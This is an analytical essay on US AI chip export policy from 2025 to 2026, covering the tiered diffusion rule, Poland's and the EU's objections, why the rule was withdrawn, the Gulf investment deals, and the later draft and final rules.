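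The rule limited where companies with universal certification could put their AI computing power. They could put no more than 25% of it outside the United States and the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The limits applied only to companies that took universal status, although PISM describes the 25% and 7% limits as binding on every first-tier company. Companies without that status would have had to apply for ordinary licences under the national caps.

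An American cloud company with a million chips and this status could have installed 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's entire national cap, without reducing what Polish buyers could get. But it could have placed only 250,000 in the whole second tier, which included most of Asia and the Middle East, so Poland would have had to compete with those countries for a share.

To get certified, a company had to meet detailed security conditions, meaning requirements on how it guarded, used and accounted for its chips:

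- Its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest standard that the American government sets for unclassified cloud services, with an outside audit every year. Rooms containing servers could have no windows.
- It needed round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
- It could not give unescorted access to anybody who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of a third-tier country.
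- It had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from Chinese companies, and follow American rules on investment in China even if it was not American.
- Twice a year it had to report to BIS where its chips were. Companies with national certification also had to list their customers and show that they could verify a chip's location, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

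BIS could audit the company's records and sites and withdraw certification if it found violations. These conditions went well beyond preventing theft, because a second-tier company would have had to let Washington influence its choice of suppliers, investments and staff.

A Polish company seeking national certification might also have needed its government to reach an agreement with Washington. One part of the rule made such an agreement a condition of certification, while another provided only that Washington "may" seek assurances first. If the stricter reading was right, good security alone would not have let the company exceed the cap, and either government could later have put the company's certification at risk by ending the agreement.

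### Controls on model weights

The rule also introduced a licence requirement for the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 calculations. BIS planned to refuse most licences for companies based outside the first tier. Companies from the first tier could store such weights in most countries if the site was secure.

BIS left out published weights because it thought their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained on that much computing power. It also left out closed models less capable than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal them.

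This control covered models trained outside the United States, because BIS applied a new version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule to weights produced on American-controlled chips. A French laboratory that trained a large closed model on Nvidia processors could not have given the weights to a Polish company without an American licence. The Polish company could still have used the model over the internet, because BIS imposed no new restriction on remote use. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 went further by restricting remote use.

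### What 50,000 chips meant for Poland

According to PISM, Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips installed in January 2025, mostly at universities and research centres. PISM correctly says this number equals 10% of the purchase limit, but those chips did not count towards the limit because they had arrived before 2025. Poland could therefore have acquired another 50,000, ten times its existing stock, plus whatever certified companies and small buyers brought in.

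Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, gave a similar figure for new purchases, saying that Poland would use less than 10% of the limit in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025). At that rate, Poland would have used less than a third of the cap in three years.

Money limited Poland's chip purchases more than the US rule did. The government had announced 1 billion zloty (€235 million) for AI, including a Polish language model, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). If chips cost around €30,000 each, the whole sum would buy fewer than 8,000.

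The cap would not even have prevented Poland from training a large model in 2025. A chip rated at 15,800 can do nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a reasonable assumption, 50,000 chips would reach the threshold for controlled weights, 10^26 operations, in about two months. However, one buyer would have needed the country's whole allocation. PISM also thought that 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model.

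A frontier training run of 10^27 calculations, however, would take the same chips about 19 months, by which time competitors would have moved on to larger runs. BIS itself noted that leading developers were multiplying the scale of their training every year, but the national cap was fixed until the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Poland's cap, which covered all its uncertified buyers together, was about 3% of that.

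Certification would have let companies buy more chips but kept them behind the leaders. BIS set the quarterly limits for nationally certified companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A certified company would also have needed separate permission to train a controlled model in any second-tier country, however many chips it had. So the limit on frontier training was deliberate, and BIS said that buyers under the national caps would be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

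Poland may have had no realistic prospect of training a frontier model by 2027, and its government did not claim otherwise. Standerski acknowledged that the limit would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026. He complained that planning was difficult because Washington had made the decision arbitrarily and could make another. BIS had set no figures for the years after 2027 and intended to review the caps annually. That uncertainty is a serious problem for a company deciding whether to build a data centre that will need new chips for a decade.

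The government's ambitions also exceeded its current purchases. Digital minister Krzysztof Gawkowski told parliament in the week of the announcement that Poland would become a European leader in building AI factories, the EU's term for its AI computing centres. Standerski conceded that Poland was far from reaching the cap but called American policy a problem "in the longer term", according to Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies US restricts AI chip exports to Poland* (2025). PISM worried that second-tier countries would end up importing the most advanced models from elsewhere.

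### A divided single market

The first tier included ten of the EU's 27 members. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 excluded members as Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004, including Poland and Cyprus.

Most accounts put all 17 EU members outside the first tier in the second. But Mayer Brown lists Cyprus among the countries under American arms embargoes, for which BIS would normally refuse licences. Cyprus therefore probably faced stricter treatment, and the second tier seems to have contained 16 EU members.

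The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. It negotiates trade for all 27 members, so a rule that treated them differently challenged its role. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that it was in America's own interest to let the EU buy chips "without limitations". It described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. It asked for this access for the EU as a whole and did not name any of the excluded countries.

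Members of the European Parliament raised the single market in a question to the Commission, saying that the tiers jeopardised the EU's common approach to AI. The Parliament scheduled a debate for the evening of 11 February, with Virkkunen answering for the Commission, according to the European Parliament's *EP TODAY, Tuesday, 11 February*. It planned no resolution, so the debate would not produce a formal request to Washington.

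European supercomputers were a practical example of what the MEPs feared. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported concern that the rule could derail plans to train models on them. Poland had joined a consortium building such a machine in Finland, due in 2026, and its science ministry had set aside €10 million for the project. Finland was in the first tier. If the machine's owner bought chips under the exemption, Polish researchers could have used it for most work, but they would have needed BIS's permission to train a closed model above the threshold. Few academic projects come near 10^26 calculations, so the restriction would have mattered more to a company hoping to spin out of one.

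### Public complaints

Poland's objections are better documented than those of any other excluded country. On 15 January, Gawkowski said that the United States had not told Poland about the decision and did not understand that Poland was "a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. He called for equal treatment of all EU countries and asked the Polish foreign minister to act. Two weeks later, a Polish minister told two European Parliament committees that the decision was arbitrary and had no substantive basis, according to Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

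Polish technology associations also appealed to the alliance. PTI's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025) cited American troops in Poland, Polish purchases of American weapons, and Polish service in Iraq and Afghanistan. It asked the new administration to put Poland in the first category as soon as possible.

These arguments had little to do with the criteria BIS had published. A country can be a loyal military ally and still have weak controls on the resale of chips. To address the criteria, Poland would have needed to explain how its customs and licensing officials prevented diversion, which was hard to do without knowing what it had failed on. Standerski later said the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason for placing Poland in the second tier.

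Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official at the Commission, told MEPs on 19 February that the Commission had also asked Washington for an explanation but that Washington had "simply not given us" one, as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy*. Some of the MEPs were annoyed that he could not tell them more. He said talks were on hold until the American side had settled its position on AI.

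Portugal, Switzerland and Israel had similar grounds for complaint, and PISM questioned the exclusion of Switzerland and Israel. Much less is on the public record about what the three governments did, but that doesn't mean they accepted the rule, since a government that expects to win an exception in private has good reason to avoid a public quarrel. Portugal could rely on the Commission to object for it, while Switzerland and Israel had to make their own case. Poland was also unusually well placed to be heard, because it held the rotating presidency of the EU Council at the time.

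### Requests made in private

The first documented private objection came before the rule. Virkkunen and Šefčovič said on 13 January that they had "already shared" their concerns with the Biden administration. The White House said it had spent ten months consulting companies, members of Congress, and foreign allies and partners. Poland's digital ministry said nobody had consulted it. Both accounts may be true if the administration spoke to the Commission and some allies but not to Poland.

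BIS went ahead with dividing the EU despite the Commission's objection. The Commission may have won less visible concessions, such as a higher cap or the four months companies had to comply, but there is no public evidence for this. BIS said the delay gave companies time to study the rule and comment on it.

Officials from Poland's digital, economic development and foreign ministries met representatives of the State Department on 16 January, according to a government reply to a parliamentary question published by the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament. On 6 February, Poland and other EU member states sent the European Commission their national positions on the rule, at its request. The Commission promised to raise the matter with the new administration. Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reported that Poland's talks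 with the Trump administration would last until mid-May.

Gawkowski also raised the limits with Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris that month, Standerski said in an interview reposted by Froggyweb. Standerski called the dialogue with the new administration "very constructive" and saw "a big chance" of a place in the first tier. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to the interviewer's request for comment.

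This is reasonable evidence that Poland made private requests at a high level, but weaker evidence of how Washington received them, because all of it comes from Polish officials, who needed to show voters and MPs that they were doing something. We also know less about the purpose of the January meeting than about that of the Paris conversation, because the government mentioned the meeting when asked whether it would resist Poland's "marginalisation", a broader subject than chips.

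BIS also had a formal channel for written comments, open until 15 May, the day companies would have to start complying. This timetable was better for allies than that of the December 2024 machine rule, which took effect before comments were due. The Federal Register (2025) recorded 67 comments, a small number for a rule that affected most of the world. Governments may have preferred to lobby through their embassies.

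Under the rule, an excluded government could double its country's cap by reaching an agreement, and BIS was to publish a list of the countries that had reached one. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the list was still empty in July 2025, after Washington had announced the rule's withdrawal. Doubling the cap was worth little to a country that expected to use only a small part of it, and Poland wanted to leave the second tier altogether.

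### Did the first-tier allies help?

The EU members left out of the first tier got support from institutions that also represented the ten members in it. The Commission spoke for the whole EU, and DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, objected to unequal treatment among EU members and among NATO allies. There is no good public evidence that any first-tier government used its own contacts in Washington to help the excluded members. Germany or the Netherlands may have supported them privately or in a national position sent to the Commission.

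First-tier governments had mixed incentives. The location limits favoured their countries as sites for new data centres, since certified companies could not put more than a quarter of their computing power in the second tier. France and Ireland stood to gain investment that might otherwise have gone to Poland or Portugal. But their companies faced paperwork and restrictions on customers elsewhere in the EU. The Netherlands could have tried to link the issue to its cooperation over ASML, but it had just spent two years trying to settle that dispute.

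PISM recommended that Poland join the EU's other second-tier members in a diplomatic effort to get into the first tier. It suggested negotiating through the Polish presidency and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council while the comment period was open. It also advised working with American companies that opposed the rule, above all Nvidia.

These partners did not all want the same thing. Poland's loyalty as an ally was an argument for moving it up a tier, but that argument did not apply to a neutral country such as Austria. The single-market argument applied to all 17 excluded EU members but not to Switzerland or Israel. Nvidia wanted to sell as many chips as possible everywhere, so moving up a few European countries would have solved only a small part of its problem.

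Joining forces with Nvidia made Poland more likely to succeed but would make Poland's own influence harder to detect, because Nvidia would have at least as good a claim to the credit if Washington abandoned the whole rule.

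## Why the tiered rule was withdrawn, February to May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the diffusion rule and that it planned to rescind it entirely. Poland and the other excluded allies no longer faced a cap they had complained about for four months. Their complaints probably had little to do with the decision, because several stronger actors also wanted the rule gone.

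### The stated reasons

BIS said it dropped the rule mainly because the rule would have stifled American innovation and had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that analyses trade and sanctions risks.

When the plan leaked on 7 May, the department's spokeswoman called the rule complex, bureaucratic and bad for American innovation. She also said officials "didn't like the tiered system" and that the rule was "unenforceable", according to techpartner.news' *Trump administration to rescind and replace Biden-era global AI chip export curbs*. In these first remarks, as quoted by reporters, she did not mention any foreign government's objections. Officials may have disliked the tiers partly because of the offence they caused, but "unenforceable" suggests they were concerned about their own workload.

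"Dozens of countries" also includes many that are not allies. Two members of the House of Representatives counted over 150 countries in the second tier. The law firm O'Melveny summarised BIS's concern as harm to American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Even if BIS was sincere about the diplomatic reason, it may have been thinking more of the United Arab Emirates or India than of an ally like Poland.

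### Who wanted the rule gone, and when

Companies, members of Congress and foreign governments all objected to the rule, but they asked for different things.

| Who | When | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | From January 2025 | Repeal of the whole rule |
| European Commission | 13 January | Unlimited chip purchases for the whole EU |
| Poland | From 15 January | Equal treatment with first-tier EU members |
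| Microsoft | 27 February | No caps and no second tier for allies, but the same security standards |
| Seven Republican senators | Early April | Withdrawal before 15 May, then a replacement |
| Two Republican House members | 30 April | Withdrawal or fundamental changes |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | By early May | Looser limits on their own purchases |

Nvidia and other chip companies had lobbied against the caps in the last weeks of the Biden administration, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, also spoke out against the rule, according to eeNews Europe. After the inauguration, it reportedly suggested that the new administration assess Biden's chip policies (DLA Piper, 2025). Oracle was planning to expand its data centres in Malaysia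 well past the rule's limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025).

The industry was not unanimous. Axios reported that Anthropic argued against export rules that were too lenient. The new administration could therefore have kept strict limits with some support from American AI companies.

The Biden administration issued the rule despite having heard objections from both Nvidia and the European Commission. Those objections hardly changed between January and May, so the change of administration is the best-supported cause of the withdrawal. Axios described the rule as a "top target" for Trump's team.

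The new officials did not want looser export controls in general. *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) reported on 24 February that Trump officials had recently met their Japanese and Dutch counterparts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they discussed limiting the maintenance that Tokyo Electron and ASML did at Chinese chip factories. In April the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion as a result.

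In late April the administration still seemed undecided about whether to keep the tiers. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, said on 29 April that "some voices" wanted to eliminate them but that the policy was "still a work in progress", according to the Taipei Times (2025). Officials were also considering lowering the size limit for orders that needed no licence, which would have made the rule stricter for universities and small companies in countries such as Poland.

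Eight days later, reporters learned that the administration would scrap the rule. During those eight days, the two House members sent their letter, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at a White House investment event that Trump attended. Poland was still in talks with the administration, and Trump was about to leave for the Gulf. No public evidence links any one of these to the decision. The approaching deadline may have forced officials to decide, regardless of who was lobbying them.

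The most direct report of a foreign government influencing American officials concerns the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had pledged to invest up to $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Bloomberg Law wrote that this promise "bent the conversation in the country's favor" in discussions of a chip agreement for the UAE itself. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, under an earlier rule, and still needed them after the tiered rule was withdrawn. However, the withdrawal removed national caps that a very large sale might have exceeded.

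The department announced the withdrawal on the day Trump's Gulf trip began, two days before the compliance deadline. Either the trip or the deadline could explain the date, so the timing is little help in judging the Gulf states' role. Neither Gulf state had a mutual-defence treaty with the United States, so if their lobbying did help to end the rule, that is better evidence of the influence of investment money than of allies.

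### If no ally had objected

The administration would probably have withdrawn the rule even if no ally had objected. For their own reasons, the administration disliked the rule, the chip industry's most valuable company wanted it repealed, and Republicans in both houses of Congress had asked for its withdrawal.

The withdrawal also went further than the allies had asked. Poland wanted to be treated like Germany. The administration could have answered most of the allied complaints by moving the excluded EU members, Switzerland and Israel into the first tier and leaving the caps in place for everyone else. That would have been strong evidence of allied influence, since it would have done little for Nvidia's sales in Asia and the Gulf. Instead the administration stopped applying the tiers to any country, which was what Nvidia had asked for.

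Allied objections could have mattered more if the administration had kept some form of the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, listed new country tiers among the options still open in May, along with much tighter restrictions that would also have covered allies. Under new tiers, officials would have had to decide again where to put Poland, a decision Polish ministers had spent months preparing for.

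Some accounts give foreign governments part of the credit for the withdrawal. AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) described it as a response to complaints from "the tech industry and other countries". That may be right, but the article does not separate the influence of the two groups or show that the foreign complaints were needed.

Diplomatic harm was probably not the decisive reason for the withdrawal, given how the administration treated allies that spring. It was pressing the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their companies further, and in early April it announced new tariffs on imports from most American allies. If allied resentment had been its main concern, it would probably have eased those pressures before dropping the chip caps.

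But officials could have cared about this resentment because it hindered exports. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pointed out that Washington was urging Europe to buy more American goods while the rule left Poland unsure whether it could buy American chips. On this view, the diplomatic and commercial problems were largely the same.

Officials therefore probably believed the diplomatic reason but did not need it to withdraw the rule. A participant's account of an allied complaint settling the argument over the tiers would be good grounds for changing that judgement, but no such account is public so far.

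### Power and luck

Politico called the withdrawal a win for Europe, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. Europe certainly got what it wanted. Whether it won anything is a separate matter, and the political philosopher Brian Barry offered a way to think about it in his 1980 article *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?*

Barry's point was that an actor can get its way without having any power, because stronger actors happen to want the same thing. He called the chance that it gets the outcome it wants without trying its luck. The amount by which trying raises that chance is its decisiveness. Its overall success is the sum of the two:

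success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose, for illustration, that the rule had an 85% chance of being dropped if all the allies stayed silent and a 90% chance if they complained. Their chance of success after complaining would be 90%, but 85 points of that would be luck and only five would come from their complaints. Poland would account for only part of those five points, since the Commission was complaining too.

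The true split can't be known, but the evidence points to roughly this one. The allies were lucky that the United States had an election and that a chip company wanted to sell to everyone.

Nvidia may have been partly lucky as well, since the administration already disliked the diffusion rule. The H20 is better evidence of Nvidia's power. The administration restricted sales of that chip to China in April. In July, after Huang met Trump, it said it would license them, and licences followed in August. The meeting may not have caused the reversal, but this time Nvidia got something the administration had at first refused.

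Judging influence by what would have happened without it can be too strict when several causes are strong. If Nvidia's lobbying and the administration's own dislike of the rule were each enough to end it, removing either one would have changed nothing, so neither would count as a cause, even though something must have caused the withdrawal. This does not rescue the allies' claim, because their objections would also have to have been enough on their own. They were not enough in January, when the Biden administration heard the Commission's concerns and went ahead with the rule.

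An allied government that thinks it persuaded Washington in May 2025 may try the same approach on an issue where American companies and officials oppose what it wants, and be surprised when the approach fails.

### What the allies gave the rule's opponents

Allies may still have helped by supplying arguments to the rule's American opponents, who did cite allied grievances. Smith named Poland on 27 February, six weeks after its digital minister complained in public, and urged the administration to "stop relegating American friends and allies into a second tier". Seven senators told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "key allies and partners like Israel" had been "inexplicably excluded" from the first tier (*Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, Senator Roger Wicker's office, 2025). The House members' letter, published by Representative McCormick's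 office (2025), mentioned NATO allies and EU member states.

The Polish example is the best evidence of allied influence. Smith wrote that the leaders of partners like Poland were asking why they were in the second tier, which he could report only because they had asked. The senators could have found Israel's position in the published list of countries without hearing from its government, and the House members could have found the EU's the same way.

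Both congressional letters also gave more space to China than to allies' feelings. The senators warned that second-tier buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes, and the House members feared a repeat of 5G mobile networks, where they thought the United States had lost its lead. This argument depends on buyers being willing to switch to Chinese suppliers. Poland had stressed its loyalty to the United States, so a threat to buy from China would not have been very credible. Countries in Southeast Asia and the Gulf were more useful examples because they had fewer ties to Washington.

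It is also hard to find a decision that these borrowed arguments changed. Microsoft, which used Poland's case the most, wanted to keep the rule's security standards and remove only the caps and the second tier for allies. The administration shelved the whole rule, including those standards. Senator Pete Ricketts, who led the senators' letter, welcomed the news on 7 May and asked for a new rule to promote partnership with "friends and allies", according to his office (2025). By July, Semafor was reporting that there might be no replacement.

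In Barry's terms, an actor gains some decisiveness by supplying arguments, and gains more if its partners are short of them. Nvidia and its supporters already had plenty, including lost sales, paperwork and Chinese competition. Allied grievances made the case against the rule more respectable, because a company asking to sell more chips sounds better when it also speaks up for a friendly country, but this probably helped only a little.

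Complaining still made sense for Poland, because it took little effort and the Polish government could not have known in January that the whole rule would be withdrawn. If the tiers had survived in some form, Poland would have been among the first candidates to move to a higher one.

### Eighteen months on the books

The May 2025 announcement did not repeal the tiered rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that BIS published two versions of the announcement. BIS wrote on its web page that the department had "announced" a rescission, but wrote in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. The department later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

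BIS first tried to complete the rescission in early 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as rescinding "portions" of the diffusion rule.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule that Congress had a right to review. GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was one, because it suspended the licensing requirements for everybody. The department should therefore have submitted that order to Congress before it took effect. The planned rescission did not count because it was not yet a final action. The diffusion rule was still legally in force a year after the announcement.

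Lawyers at Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule despite the government's promise not to enforce it, because the government has five years to bring a case over a violation. Allied buyers had to rely on the same promise, so the uncertainty that Poland had complained about remained.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the worldwide licence requirement and stated that the diffusion rule had "never been enforced". The new rule also ended the classification that had controlled model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the old rule's licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced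 chips.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the 2026 rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An ally that had raised its concerns about chip exports only with the Commerce Department would not have reached the officials who wrote the rule.

The 2026 rule also sorts countries, though far fewer than the tiered rule did. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Poland is not on the list, so its companies can buy chips for their own use without an American licence. They may need one if their data centres sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

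Thailand and Poland are both treaty allies of the United States, and both were in the second tier in January 2025. Poland complained loudly and escaped the later requirement, but concern about chips reaching China may explain this better than lobbying does. Bloomberg Law reported that American officials were already planning curbs on Thailand and Malaysia in May 2025 because they believed both countries had let chips through to China. BIS cited the risk of diversion again in 2026. Thailand can submit written comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the requirement took effect.

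## Security and investment conditions on chip sales, May 2025 to March 2026

When the Trump administration shelved the tiered rule in May 2025, it had no replacement ready. It was already bargaining with individual governments over how many chips their companies could buy and what the United States would get in return. Allies now have no published tier to complain about, and what a country can buy depends largely on what it can offer. The first big agreements were with two rich Gulf states that are American partners but not treaty allies.

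### The Gulf agreements

The UAE and Saudi Arabia already needed American licences for advanced chips, so Washington could attach conditions to their purchases without writing a new rule. Both countries agreed to invest in the United States, according to a Commerce Department statement that Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026. The UAE reportedly agreed to match its own new AI data centres one for one with investment in American ones. Saudi Arabia also had to give government-to-government assurances before buying advanced chips. Such assurances make the buyer's government, not just the company, answerable to Washington for what happens to the chips.

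Assurances can help keep chips out of China. Investment in the United States doesn't make a chip in Abu Dhabi harder to divert, but it brings in money, which Reuters called one of Trump's top priorities, and it limits how far the balance of computing power can shift abroad. If every new data centre in the Gulf comes with an equal one in the United States, the Gulf can host at most half of what the two sides build under the agreement. The Biden administration had pursued a similar aim by limiting where certified companies could put their chips.

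Most allies did not have to bargain in this way during 2025, because Washington was not enforcing the tiered rule.

### The draft rule of February 2026

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have brought allies into the same kind of bargaining. Companies would have needed American permission for almost all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The department said publicly that it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its "historic Middle East agreements".

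Reuters saw a document that set out conditions by the number of chips:

| Chips | Reported condition |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them being linked into a cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the American government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by American export control officials as well |
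| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The software restriction made the exemption for small orders less useful, because a university that accepted the restriction might have been able to run many small jobs but not one large one. The tiered rule would have let a buyer order about 1,700 chips a year without a licence or any such restriction.

The investment condition would have started at 200,000 chips, roughly the number that the expert interviewed by Transformer thought a training run of 10^27 calculations would need. At about that scale, a country could attempt to train a frontier model. Reuters described the condition as a demand on foreign nations, so a French developer that wanted a cluster of this size might have depended on its government's relations with Washington as well as on its own security. The document gave security guarantees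 as an alternative to investment. An ally with good controls might therefore have avoided investing, but American officials would have decided whether its guarantees were good enough.

The draft would also have given Poland a form of the equal treatment it had asked for, because Germany would have lost its exemption. Poland would no longer have faced a fixed national cap, but its government would have had to give assurances for all but small orders. For Germany, Japan and the other first-tier countries, the draft was worse than the rule it was meant to replace.

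Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden who had moved to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the plan could help to stop diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad" and said that applying them globally raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage in negotiations with allies more than it wanted security. The investment condition supports that concern. The inspections and assurances are easier to defend, since chips can be diverted from friendly countries too.

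At the same time, the administration was loosening its policy on China. In December 2025 it had agreed to let China buy Nvidia's second-most-advanced AI chips, although security requirements were holding up the shipments. An allied government could reasonably have asked why it now needed a licence for a small cluster.

### What matching investment would cost a buyer

Reuters did not report a ratio for the draft's investment condition. If Washington had used the UAE's one-to-one ratio, the cost to a buyer would have depended mostly on how well the American investment performed.

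Suppose a country wants 200,000 chips at about $30,000 each, or $6 billion in total. If the buildings, power supply and networking add $4 billion, the data centre costs $10 billion. The country must then invest another $10 billion in American data centres, so it has to raise $20 billion to build a $10 billion data centre at home.

The second $10 billion is an investment and not a fee, because the country owns what it has paid for. The lasting cost is the difference between what the money costs to raise and what it earns:

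annual cost = matching investment × (cost of capital − return)

If the country pays 8% for its capital and earns 5% in the United States, the condition costs it $300 million a year. Over five years that adds $1.5 billion, or 15%, to the price of the data centre at home. If the American investment also earns 8%, the condition adds no cost, though the country still has to raise the money. If the investment fails completely, the condition more than doubles the price of the project.

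This is why the condition suited the Gulf states. The UAE had already pledged to invest up to 140 times as much in the United States, and may well have wanted to own American data centres anyway. The same sum would have been nearly forty times the 1 billion zloty Poland's government had announced for AI, but Poland was buying far too few chips to reach the threshold. The condition would therefore have mattered more to a country such as France or Japan, whose government could probably find the money but would have to explain to voters why it was paying for data centres in another country.

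The effect of the condition would have depended largely on which investments Washington agreed to count. European and Japanese investors already put large sums into the United States, and if officials had counted those, some allies could have met the condition with little new investment. An ally with good contacts in Washington could have lobbied specifically for its existing investments to count.

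### The withdrawal on 13 March

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, 15 days after sending it for review. The official notice gave no reason. An administration official said only that the rule had been a draft and that all discussions of it were preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

A former official suggested in *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) that people in the administration disagreed about how to achieve AI dominance while addressing national security concerns. People familiar with the draft also told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome, although the department had promised on 5 March that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework.

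There is no public evidence that allied pressure caused the withdrawal. Neither the Reuters nor the Bloomberg report mentions a protest by an allied government, and the allies had little time to organise one, because the details became public only eight days before the draft was withdrawn. Some allies may have learned of the draft earlier and objected in private. The State Department or another agency may also have passed on allied concerns during the review, which outsiders would see as a disagreement within the administration.

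Allied governments complained publicly about the tiered rule for four months in 2025. A year later they had hardly any time to complain publicly, and the department still dropped a plan they would have disliked. These are only two cases, but they fit the view that the allies were lucky both times. The main argument against this view is that officials remembered the earlier complaints and expected more. If so, Poland and the European Commission had some influence on the 2026 draft without commenting on it, but no official has yet cited the earlier complaints as a reason for dropping the plan.

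### The rule that followed in November 2026

The department did not replace the draft for eight months. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 was much narrower, covering chips for five countries and data centres with large Chinese customers. Neither the bureau's summary nor Morrison Foerster's account of the rule mentions a requirement to invest in the United States.

The limit for data centres with Chinese customers is 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100-class chips. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources as a network, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. None of this affects a Polish or German operator with no large Chinese customers, so most allies got far better terms than the February draft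 had offered.

However, the rule leaves Washington plenty of room to bargain with individual countries. The Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This gives allies that want to stay off the list a reason to police their own data centres before being asked.

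The rule also affects South Korea, which is not on the list. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies, so the rule makes it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to show that a chip they are making for a foreign designer is not a controlled AI chip. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), this affects Samsung's contract manufacturing business and Korean packaging companies, which had used a faster procedure for orders from designers in third countries.

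### South Korean factories in China

By then, South Korea, a treaty ally, had faced a different American condition for more than a year. Its two big memory chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, own factories in China that use American equipment. After the Biden administration restricted exports of such equipment in 2022, both companies obtained "validated end-user" status, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025). This let them keep supplying the factories without a separate licence for each shipment.

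The Trump administration revoked that status in 2025, effective 31 December. It did the same to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's factory in Nanjing, Fortune (2025) reported in early September. According to The Diplomat's *US Policy Shift Complicates South Korean Semiconductor Operations in China* (2025), Samsung and SK Hynix now expected to need individual licences for American equipment, which threatened the long-term viability of their Chinese factories. A chip factory needs a steady supply of parts and replacement tools, so even slow approvals could seriously harm it.

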